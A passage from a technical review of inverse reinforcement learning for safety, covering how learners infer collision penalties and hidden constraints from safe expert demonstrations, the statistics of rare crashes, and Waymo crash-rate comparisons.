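If nobody can list the unsafe states, one fallback is to distrust every state that the data don't cover. *CLARE* (2023) applies this idea to offline learning, where a reward that is wrong about unfamiliar states can mislead the agent, and the agent can't discover the error by trying actions. It adds lower-quality but more varied data to the expert's demonstrations to cover more states and actions. It scores those that remain uncovered conservatively, which encourages the policy to stay where there are data.

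Giving a low score to every state the experts never visited is a sensible default, but it doesn't distinguish harmless states from dangerous ones. A car trained this way may fail to swerve onto an empty hard shoulder to avoid a crash if no expert in the data ever had to. Staying close to the data works best when the agent can always remain in familiar situations, but in traffic other drivers can force it into unfamiliar ones.

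*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) claims that expert demonstrations alone can't show the intention to avoid dangerous situations. It proposes observing an agent that is still learning, so that the record includes behaviour the agent later abandons. The claim about experts is a little too strong, since Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned a negative weight for collisions from a driver who never crashed, by comparing the driver with candidate policies that hit cars.

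### Contrast: learning from the learner's own accidents

Maximum-entropy IRL depends on the learner's accidents in the same way. Recent papers such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still use its gradient, the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. Let $w_c$ be the weight on a feature that is 1 if a trajectory contains a collision and 0 otherwise. If the expert never collides, the gradient for $w_c$ is $-q$, where $q$ is the probability that the learner's trajectory contains a collision. If the learner never collides either, the gradient is zero and the weight keeps its initial value. If the learner collides, the weight falls. Collisions then become less likely under the model, so the next update is smaller.

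Learning slows down quickly, as a small example shows. Suppose two options differ only in that one ends in a collision, and $w_c$ starts at zero, so the learner initially chooses the collision half the time. With a step size of 1, the weight reaches −2 after eight updates, when the chance of a collision is about 12%. It takes about 150 updates to reach −5 (0.7%) and about 22,000 to reach −10 (0.005%). The weight has no natural stopping point, because only an infinite penalty would reduce the learner's collisions to exactly zero. Its final value therefore depends on when the engineer stops training, or on a separate term that keeps the weights small.

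In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) learned rewards for individual drivers from recordings of real traffic on a 640-metre stretch of the US-101 highway. For each five-second piece of recorded driving, they generated about 30 alternative trajectories, with different speeds and lane changes, and ran them in a simulation where nearby cars could brake in response. Some of the alternatives ended in collisions with other cars or the kerb, so the learner could compare the recorded driving with collisions, which the recordings lacked. Even so, they fixed the collision weight at −10 by hand, because this predicted the drivers' behaviour better than learning the weight did.

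Huang and colleagues don't explain why, but the two-option example suggests a possible reason. Like many researchers, they subtract a small multiple of the squared weights from the objective to prevent overfitting. This penalty pulls the collision weight towards zero in proportion to its size, while the demonstrations' push towards a more negative weight shrinks as the learner collides less often. With 35 demonstrations and their multiple of 0.01, the two effects balance at a weight of about −5.7 in the two-option example, where the learner still collides about once in 300 tries.

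In the two-option example, an agent that always picks the higher-scoring option will avoid the collision with any negative weight, because nothing competes with safety. When the dangerous option is also faster, the size of the weight determines which option the agent picks.

### Getting the contrast without the accidents

Accidents in a simulator do no damage, but many IRL methods have the learner practise in the environment it is learning to act in. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) points out that the repeated interaction this requires can be inherently unsafe in applications such as driving and aircraft control. According to *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner also often spends most of its interactions on policies quite unlike the expert's, searching for a little reward.

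That paper proposes training the learner on a mixture of its own and the expert's data, so that it needs less exploration. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar argument, that a learner trying to imitate the expert only needs to compete with policies that visit similar states. Both proposals aim mainly at efficiency, and staying near the expert should make training less dangerous too. But staying near the expert also removes the visits that would lower the weight on an event the expert avoids. If a learner stays so close to good driving that it never hits anything, the gradient on its collision weight is zero. Safer training therefore makes it harder to learn a well-founded collision penalty, unless the failures come from another source.

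Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, try to make the learner more careful while it is still training. They restrict the learned reward to a form based on a barrier function $h(s)$, a score that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones (the opposite sign to the $h$ that defined doomed states). In its simplest form, the condition for a safe step from $s$ to $s'$ is

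$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the score may fall by at most a tenth of its current value in one step, so an agent that starts in a safe state can approach the boundary but can't cross it.

Vishwakarma and colleagues assume that everything the expert did was safe and everything the learner does is unsafe, so nobody has to label individual states. The second assumption is false for much of what the learner does, and they describe it as a simplification. In the maze experiment, they moved the horizontal walls during training and then placed a vertical wall in the middle for the test. They report that the barrier function recognised obstacles that never appeared in the expert's data, and that the method significantly reduced collisions during training. They also tested the method on a real robot with new arrangements of obstacles.

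This narrows the contrast gap but does not close it. The learner had hit walls in its own practice runs, so its data included unsafe states that the expert's data lacked. Having fewer collisions in training is useful for a small robot in a maze, but even a few would be too many for a car driving among pedestrians.

### Severity: avoidance gives only a lower bound

Suppose a driver can choose between a short route and a detour. The detour costs 2 points in time and fuel. The short route carries a probability of 0.01 of an accident that costs $C$ points. A driver who minimises expected cost takes the detour if

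$$0.01 \times C > 2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad C > 200.$$

Seeing the driver take the detour therefore shows only that the penalty for an accident is more than 200 points. The true figure could be 201 or 1,000,000. The difference doesn't matter on this road, because the detour is the better choice either way.

Now the agent comes to another road with the same detour, where the short route carries a risk of only 0.0001. If an accident costs 201, the expected loss on the short route is 0.02 points and the agent should take it. If an accident costs 1,000,000, the expected loss is 100 points and it should take the detour. The agent can therefore choose the wrong route even if its learned reward explained every demonstration perfectly.

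More demonstrations of the same choice barely help. Under the maximum-entropy model, with all costs in units of reward, a driver facing the 0.01 risk takes the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{-(0.01C-2)})$. If we watch 100 drivers and all of them take the detour, a cost of 201 becomes very implausible, because at that cost drivers would split about evenly. But the probability of seeing 100 detours is 97% at a cost of 1,000 and practically 100% at a cost of 1,000,000. We can hardly distinguish these two costs from the data, and with a cost of 1,000 the agent still takes the wrong route on the second road.

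Seeing a driver accept a risk would help, because it puts an upper bound on the severity of an accident. If the same driver takes the short route when the chance of an accident is one in a million, then the penalty for an accident is less than 2,000,000 points. Experts accept small risks whenever they drive, so their behaviour does contain such bounds. To use them, the learner has to know how large each accepted risk was and what the expert gained by accepting it.

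### Reading severity from carefulness

In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) begin by observing that people become more careful when something terrible could happen. For example, an operator might slow a robot down when a person is nearby. They also mention that infant animals learn to fear a predator from a parent's reaction, without having to see an attack.

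The test environment is a grid of four by six cells with a cliff along one edge and the goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off ends the run with a very large penalty, reaching the goal earns a medium reward, and each move has a small penalty. Moves sometimes go in a random direction, but the agent can make this less likely by choosing a higher level of carefulness $c$ for each move. It goes where it intended with probability $1 - 2^{-c}$, and the penalty for the move rises in proportion to $c$.

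Each extra level halves the chance of a slip, so the level an expert chooses gives both a lower and an upper bound on the penalty for falling. Suppose each extra level subtracts 1 point, a quarter of slips from a certain cell go over the cliff, and an expert there chooses level 6. We ignore what happens on later moves. Going from level 5 to level 6 cuts the chance of falling from 1/128 to 1/256. The expert gave up a point for that reduction, so the penalty is at least 256 points. Going on to level 7 would have cut the chance by another 1/512, and the expert did not give up a point for that, so the penalty is at most 512 points, within a factor of two of the lower bound. If the expert chooses the highest level available, however, there is no upper bound, which is the same problem as with the detour.

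Hanslope and Aitchison's baseline is a maximum-entropy method without carefulness, which provably recovers the true reward from infinite data. After 10,000 runs, it identifies the cliff and the goal but "massively underestimates" the penalty for falling. The version with 14 levels of carefulness recovers the severity of that penalty from 100 simulated runs by an optimal agent.

They then turned the grid into a game for a person, who could move more carefully by holding a key down for longer but lost more points by doing so. People don't play optimally, so this test needed an algorithm that penalises a reward for ranking other actions above the player's preferred ones, instead of ruling that reward out. Ten human runs were enough to capture how severe the fall was, although the inferred rewards varied considerably.

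The comparison with the baseline, 10,000 runs against 100, is less clean than it sounds. The baseline ran in a version of the world where moves never go wrong, so the two methods learned from different environments as well as different actions. The simulated test also capped rewards at 1,000 and searched for the reward that made the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This search favours large rewards and penalties, so the cap may have influenced the size of the penalty it found. The algorithm also treats the cost of each level of care as fixed rather than inferring it.

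The experiment also took place in a toy world, and its only human expert was one of the two researchers, who knew exactly how the game worked. The player stated a level of carefulness with every move, while a real driver's care has to be inferred from speed, following distance or hesitation. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of actions instead, but leave that for future work. The experiment is good evidence that the sacrifices an expert makes to be careful show how severe a danger is, which avoidance alone does not. It is still unknown whether a learner can get this information from ordinary driving.

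### Caution has other causes

One obstacle is that a driver's caution depends on how risky the driver believes a route is. In the detour example, a driver who wrongly thinks the short route carries a risk of 0.05 will take the detour whenever an accident costs more than 40 points, whereas a driver who knows the true risk will take it only above 200. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey connecting IRL with a similar field in economics, explain why behaviour alone can't separate preferences from beliefs. By their count, a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknown numbers in its rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but complete knowledge of the policy gives only 20 numbers from which to infer them.

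Economists often close this gap by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for rare accidents that most drivers have never experienced. Another approach is to start from a known reward. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis in which researchers could infer servers' beliefs about where to serve because the reward was obviously 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With accidents, neither the reward nor the belief is obvious. Economists can also assume a known reward for one action in every state and work out the other rewards, but if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when conditions change.

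People also differ in their attitude to risk. A risk-averse driver may take the detour even if an accident loses only 150 points, although the short route then loses fewer points on average. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) modelled this in people following another car. One participant braked early several times to keep a safe distance. In the model, this braking was a response to uncertainty about how the leading car would accelerate, and the model predicted these manoeuvres better than a risk-neutral one. A learner that ignored the uncertainty might infer that this driver considered a collision worse than other drivers did.

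Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, explicitly separate the task from the expert's attitude to risk. They assume the expert maximises the expected value of $U(G)$, where $G$ is the total reward of a run and $U$ is a utility function. The expert is neutral to risk if $U$ is a straight line and dislikes risk if $U$ is a curve that flattens out. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small decision problem with money as the reward. Ten made choices that depended on how much they had already earned, which a standard IRL model can't represent.

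Even when the reward is known, demonstrations from one environment don't determine the utility function. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can explain the same behaviour but share no optimal policy when the transition probabilities change. Observing the expert's optimal policies in every possible environment would identify the function uniquely. They describe learning the reward and the utility function together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, but don't attempt it. That is also the version that matters for a safety reward, because their method takes the reward as given, and the reward includes the penalty for an accident.

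### Asking the expert about the doubtful cases

When many rewards fit the demonstrations, a learner can keep a sample of them instead of choosing one. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw a large sample of such rewards and compute the best policy for the most probable one. For every state, they then calculate how much this policy would lose under each of the other rewards. The learner asks the expert what to do in the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest, adds the answer to its data and repeats the process. It stops when no state has a 95th percentile loss above a chosen threshold.

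In the detour example, accident penalties of 201 and 1,000,000 are both consistent with the expert's choice on the first road. If the learner currently favours 201, it plans to take the short route on the second road, where it would lose 98 points if the true penalty were 1,000,000. The second road is therefore a good one to ask the expert about. If the expert says to take the detour there too, the lower bound on the penalty rises from 200 to 20,000 without anyone having an accident.

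In a three-lane driving simulator, the questions moved towards rarer situations and corner cases as the number of initial demonstrations grew. This shows that the method chooses useful situations to ask about, but the test didn't measure whether the learner crashed less as a result. Because Brown and colleagues' learner relies on a percentile, it can also ignore the sampled rewards that penalize an accident extremely heavily, and stop asking, if they make up fewer than 5% of the sample.

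## How many demonstrations and failures would be needed

To infer how bad an accident is from the risks an expert accepts, a learner has to estimate how large those risks are. The most direct way is to count accidents, which takes many demonstrations.

### Counting rare events

Suppose each demonstration has the same probability $p$ of containing an unsafe event, independently of the others. The chance that $N$ demonstrations contain none is

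$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If the probability $p$ that a demonstration contains an unsafe event is one in 100,000, a set of 10,000 demonstrations has a 90% chance of containing no unsafe events, and a set of 100,000 still has a 37% chance. It takes about 300,000 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe event.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of unsafe events when none have been observed. Setting $e^{-pN}$ equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/N$, so after zero events in $N$ trials, the rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 10,000 demonstrations with no unsafe events can't rule out a rate of about one in 3,300 runs.

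The rule doesn't work if someone has removed the failures from the demonstrations. With Zhou and Li's selected grid-world demonstrations, it would put the expert's failure rate below 0.03%, but the true rate was 24.6%.

Estimating how often dangerous events occur takes far more data than seeing one. The number of events in $N$ demonstrations averages $pN$ and has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{pN}$, so the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. A standard error of 10% requires $pN = 100$, or about $100/p$ demonstrations. If $p$ is one in 100,000, that is ten million demonstrations. The estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time.

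Errors in the estimated risk cause errors in the inferred severity. In the detour example, a learner that estimated the short route's risk at twice its true value would halve its lower bound on the severity of an accident.

### Crash rates on real roads

One in 100,000 is a realistic figure for driving. In the United States in 2022, about 3.3 vehicles were in police-reported crashes for every million miles driven, according to national figures that Waymo cites. A three-mile trip therefore has about a one in 100,000 chance of such a crash, and ten million trips would cover 30 million miles. The true crash rate is higher because many crashes go unreported. The US road safety regulator estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

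Serious crashes are much rarer. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

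An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of the earlier miles. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, though the rate was higher in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. That gives a learner only about three examples. At this rate, 100 serious crashes would take about nine billion miles. Even at the human rate of roughly one death per hundred million miles, 100 deaths would take about ten billion miles. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at 4 million, ten billion miles would take about 48 years.

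In three areas the cars had no serious crashes at all, so the rule of three applies:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Highest rate compatible with zero crashes (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is long enough to show that the cars have fewer serious crashes than people do. The Atlanta record alone is too short to show this, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of driving those miles without a serious crash.

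### What Abbeel and Ng's bound promises

IRL doesn't have to estimate the crash rate as such, so its own theorems might be more encouraging. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm needs no more than

$$m = \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Here $k$ is the number of features, each between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's expected reward is then at most $\epsilon$ below the expert's, for any true weights whose absolute values add up to no more than 1. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $m$ bounded measurements is likely to stray from the true mean. It applies the inequality to every feature count and chooses $m$ so that all of them are probably accurate at once.

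The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, which is useful for a task as varied as driving. With 15 features, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, it requires about 1.9 million demonstrations for a tolerance of $\epsilon = 1$, which is 1% of the largest possible feature count. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about 19 billion. These are worst-case figures, and in practice Abbeel and Ng learned each driving style from a single two-minute drive.

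The formula also leaves out the probability of a crash, which is a weakness for safety. The theorem guarantees that average feature counts will be within a tolerance, but a rare crash hardly changes an average. For example, two policies might have the same feature counts except that one crashes in one extra run out of 10,000. If a crash sets the collision feature to 1 for a single step and ends the run, their collision counts differ by at most 0.0001. That is a hundredth of the 0.01 tolerance, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the extra crashes, even with 19 billion demonstrations. The tolerance would even allow one extra crash in every hundred runs.

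The "nice" policy learned in the driving simulator is a similar case. Its scaled collision count was 0.0001, while the demonstrator's was zero. If we read that count as a share of driving time, the policy spends a tenth of a second in collision about every 17 minutes, or every 16 miles at the simulator's speed. This is an excellent match by the theorem's standard, but it would be a terrible safety record on real roads.

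Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the Hoeffding bound on the number of demonstrations by 10,000. This exaggerates the difficulty because the bound doesn't account for how little a feature varies when it is almost always zero. Simple counting gives a fairer figure of about a million demonstrations to estimate a crash rate of one in 10,000 to within 10%.

### Bounds for the whole set of possible rewards

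More recent theory tries to recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

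where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run. The estimated set must be within $\epsilon$ of the true one, meaning that every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most $\epsilon$ at every state, action and step. Sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this bound, up to logarithmic factors.

This formula also doesn't depend on how rare the dangerous events are, because it assumes the learner can query the environment and the expert in any state. Asking what an expert would do with a lorry 30 metres ahead takes one query, however seldom that happens in traffic. A company working from a driving log can't choose which states to query. Even a perfect answer wouldn't determine how large the accident penalty should be, since the feasible set contains every penalty consistent with the expert's choices.

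Metelli and colleagues also found a problem with rewards that depend only on the state. In their example, the expert chooses an action that has a slightly more than 50% chance of leading to the better of two states. A learner that estimates this chance at slightly less than 50% will infer that the expert prefers the worse state. They present this as a limitation of their formulation, not as proof that such rewards are unlearnable.

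Suppose easing off carries a crash risk of one in 100,000 and following closely carries a risk of two in 100,000. A standard statistical test would need about 2.4 million trials of each to tell the two risks apart reliably. With much less data, a learner could easily conclude that careful drivers choose the more dangerous option.

If the learner has only a fixed dataset, the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the relevant states. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites an upper bound on the order of $H^4S^2C^*/\epsilon^2$, where $C^*$ is larger when coverage is poor. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes another option, which is to estimate one set that lies inside the feasible set and another that contains it.

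The most explicit result about rare states comes from Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They recover one particular reward, the average over a bounded part of the feasible set. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\log\frac{|S_E|}{\delta}$$

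demonstrations, each at least as many steps long as there are states. $S_E$ is the set of states the expert can reach, and $p_{\min}$ is the probability that a demonstration visits the rarest of them. This is the $(1-p)^N$ argument applied to every state at once. With 1,000 reachable states, the rarest at one in 100,000, and 95% confidence, it gives about 990,000 demonstrations. If the expert's actions vary, the requirement also grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$ and to one over a lower limit on the probability of the expert's rarest action.

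Demonstrations provide information only about the states the expert visits. In any other state, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives each of the $A$ actions the same score, $1/A$. It therefore scores a collision the same as a quiet side street if no expert has encountered either.

Less skilled demonstrators would visit more states, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that including them makes the estimation problem statistically harder than with one optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use no optimal expert in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Someone specifies a limit on how far each demonstrator can be from optimal, and the learner discards every reward under which a demonstrator would exceed that limit.

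An imperfect expert's failures can provide an upper bound on severity, which a perfect expert's data lack, but only if we know a limit on how much reward the expert's mistakes lose on average. If a driver crashes once in 100,000 trips and mistakes lose the driver at most 1 point per trip on average, the penalty for a crash can't be more than about 100,000 points.

Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set of rewards if the declared shortfall is smaller than

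$$\frac{\text{share of time spent in state-action pairs that are new to the data}}{\text{number of pairs already in the data}}.$$

If the data already contain 1,000 pairs and a hundred-thousandth of the time is spent in crashes, the condition requires a shortfall below $10^{-8}$, with rewards scaled to add up to 1 across all pairs. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, a demonstrator who spends a lot of time in new situations can meet it much more easily than a good driver who has an occasional accident.

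### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue that rare events also make training inefficient, even when the data contain some. Training software adjusts a neural network's parameters in the direction given by a gradient, which it estimates by averaging over a batch of samples. When the objective is safety, samples of ordinary driving contribute almost nothing but noise to this average.

Suppose one sample in 100,000 is safety-critical and contributes +1 to some component of the gradient, while every ordinary sample contributes +1 or −1 at random. The component's true value is $p = 0.00001$. The average of $N$ samples has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the signal is as large as the noise only when $N$ reaches $1/p^2$, or ten billion. If we could recognise the ordinary samples and set their contributions to zero, the standard deviation would fall to about $\sqrt{p/N}$, and 100,000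 samples would be enough to make the signal as large as the noise.

Liu and Feng prove a general version. If ordinary samples contribute zero on average, and gradients are about as large in ordinary samples as in critical ones, the usual estimate has at least $1/p$ times the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical samples. They say the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so the growth is less severe than it sounds. They say the two conditions mainly simplify the theory and hold only approximately.

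Maximum-entropy IRL can misjudge how often the learner collides when it estimates the collision rate by sampling. If the learner collides in one trajectory out of 100,000, a batch of 10,000 will contain no collision about 90% of the time, and the collision weight won't change. When a batch does contain one, the estimated rate is ten times too high.

The variety of driving conditions makes the shortage of crashes worse. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness or a cyclist nearby, define 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of a hundred crashes leaves at least 924 of them without a crash. The learner has to generalise to these from crashes in other conditions.

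Collecting more data from ordinary driving reduces the noise only slowly and adds few crashes. Standard corrections for unbalanced data are also insufficient. Liu and Feng report that these usually work for ratios below 1,000 common examples per rare one, while in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million. The ratio rises as a system gets safer. Training only on the rare events would remove much of the noise, but someone has to identify those events first, and this training doesn't produce more of them.

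### Can near misses stand in for accidents?

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, published in 2006, recorded ordinary drivers for about a year and found roughly ten near-crashes for every crash. If crashes happen on one trip in 100,000 and near-crashes on one in 10,000, a million trips are enough to estimate the near-crash rate to within 10%.

To get from there to crashes, we need a second number:

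$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{dangerous encounter}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{dangerous encounter}),$$

where a dangerous encounter is either a near miss or a crash. At ten near misses per crash, the second factor is about 9%. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 1,000 encounters, including 90 crashes, which brings us back to nine million trips. Near misses therefore save data only if the second factor comes from somewhere else, such as a larger fleet.

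The factor also has to be the same for the policies we compare. Suppose one driver has 20 dangerous encounters per 100,000 trips and crashes in 5% of them, while another has 10 and crashes in 20%. The second driver crashes twice as often despite having half as many encounters. A learned policy can easily differ from a human expert in this way, for example by braking half a second later.

Near misses must also have the same causes as crashes. Searching driving logs for hard braking can find cases where a car detected a cyclist late and braked, but not cases where its sensors missed the cyclist completely and it happened to pass safely without slowing down.

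In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict "criticality", the probability that an unsafe event will follow within a given time. They filter out the obviously safe samples, train a classifier on the harder ones, then adjust it using only runs that ended badly. In simulations of a lunar lander and a walking robot, with more than 10,000 safe samples for every unsafe one, the model predicted criticality better than traditional approaches. A model like this could pick out near misses from a log without a hand-written definition of a near miss. But it was trained on simulated failures, so the method still needs unsafe examples, though fewer of them.

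Liu and Feng want to train on near misses as well as crashes. They would leave out the part of a crash recording before the danger begins, since it may contain nothing useful.

For IRL, a near miss shows what the expert was willing to give up to avoid a crash, such as comfort or time, which helps to bound the crash's severity. It can't show the learner a state where a crash is unavoidable, because the driver escaped. In the lorry example, where the car needs 25 metres to stop, near misses can show drivers braking from 26 or 27 metres away and stopping safely. Unless the learner knows how hard the car can brake, it can't learn from those recordings that braking at 24 metres is too late.

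## The view that safe demonstrations are enough to infer constraints

Drivers give up comfort and time even on uneventful trips, for example by waiting at a crossing or taking a longer road. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses these sacrifices to infer what the driver is avoiding, so the data need not contain any failures. If the constraint is hard, the learner only has to infer which states and actions the driver refuses, not how bad a failure would be.

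### The inference from forgone reward

Suppose a driver is going to a shop on the far side of an empty-looking lot. Driving across the lot takes one minute, the main road takes two and a back lane takes four. The driver takes the main road. An observer could reason as follows:

1. We know the task reward: the driver loses 1 point per minute.
2. The driver earns as much reward as the constraints allow.
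3. Driving across the lot would have earned more than the main road.
4. The driver did not do it.
5. Driving across the lot must therefore break a constraint that we can't see.

Perhaps the lot has a fresh layer of wet concrete. The observer can infer that something is wrong with it without ever seeing a car get stuck. But the observer can only infer that the route breaks a constraint somewhere. The concrete might cover the whole lot or just one strip in the middle.

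Real drivers don't always take the best route, so many ICRL methods weaken the second premise to the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a route is proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. The model gives these probabilities:

| Route | No hidden constraint | Lot forbidden | Back lane forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lot (1 minute) | 70.5% | 0% | 73.1% |
| Main road (2 minutes) | 26.0% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
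| Back lane (4 minutes) | 3.5% | 11.9% | 0% |

If ten recorded drivers all take the main road, forbidding the lot makes that record about 200,000 times as likely. Forbidding the back lane makes it only 1.4 times as likely, because few drivers would have used the lane anyway.

### Finding the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into an algorithm. If $\Xi_C$ is the set of trajectories that a constraint $C$ would rule out, the best explanation of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is

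$$C^* = \arg\max_C P(\Xi_C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D} \cap \Xi_C = \emptyset.$$

In words, we look for the constraint that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the expert did. For the lot, $P(\Xi_C)$ is 70.5%. The search goes as follows:

1. Use the known reward and transition probabilities to predict how the expert would behave with no hidden constraints.
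2. For every state, action and feature, calculate the share of predicted trajectories that contain it.
3. Forbid the one with the largest share, among those that appear in no demonstration.
4. Update the prediction and repeat, until a further constraint would bring it only slightly closer to the demonstrations.

The stopping rule is essential because, if the algorithm could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would always fit the demonstrations best by forbidding everything the expert didn't do.

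After $i$ rounds, the constraints rule out at least a fraction $1-((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best possible set of $i$ constraints would rule out. This fraction is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%. The guarantee concerns how well the constraints explain the data, so it doesn't mean they are the true ones.

In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move even without the ban.

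Scobee and Sastry also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had first learned the task reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it forbade only some of the squares the obstacle covered, plus three that were free. Comparing behaviour before and after a danger appears is a convincing way to establish the first premise, but it requires recordings from before the danger existed, and no such recordings exist for pedestrians.

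The algorithm needs a finite list of states and a full model of how actions work. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which estimates whether an action is allowed in a state, from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). They train a policy to maximise the reward while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids, then update the network in the direction

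$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\right],$$

where the $\tau_i$ are the $N$ demonstrations and $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of $\zeta$ over the steps of a trajectory. The update raises the network's output for what the expert does and lowers it for what the policy does. An extra term rewards the network for forbidding as little as possible.

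In their illustration, two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one. The expert takes the longer bridge. The learner practises in a simulator that has both bridges but no lion, so it can cross the short bridge many times unharmed, notice that the expert never does, and learn to avoid it. This supplies the missing contrast without any real accidents, provided that someone can build the simulator.

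The experiments used two simulated robots, whose states are described by 18 and 113 numbers, and an invisible boundary three units behind the starting point. Both robots learned to respect the boundary and matched the expert's reward. A baseline adapted from an imitation method did equally well. Anwar and colleagues then gave the learned constraints to two other agents, one of them the larger robot with two legs disabled, and only their own method's constraints allowed expert-level performance. The baselines' constraints prevented all violations but forbade so much that the agents earned less than an agent given no constraint.

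Anwar and colleagues put the boundary behind the robots because the robots move backwards more easily than forwards. A robot that ignored the boundary would therefore earn more reward, so the third premise was true by design. Tests like this show that ICRL works when the danger lies on the most rewarding route, which is the easiest case for it.

### Several tasks with the same constraint

Demonstrations of one task often provide too little evidence to infer constraints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain that a partly random policy, which is usual in maximum-entropy methods, will sometimes visit each state it can reach. The constraint that best distinguishes this policy from the expert therefore forbids every state the expert didn't visit. For example, someone who had only seen a kitchen robot make toast might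 conclude that the robot must not use the sink.

Their remedy is to combine demonstrations of different tasks that share a constraint. Someone washing dishes shows that the sink is allowed, and people don't break plates in either task. For each task $k$, the algorithm finds the policy $\pi_k$ that earns the most under the current constraint. It then looks for the constraint $c$ that penalises these policies most heavily compared with the experts,

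$$\max_c \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c)\right],$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total of $c$ under a policy and $\pi_k^E$ is the expert for task $k$. The two steps alternate.

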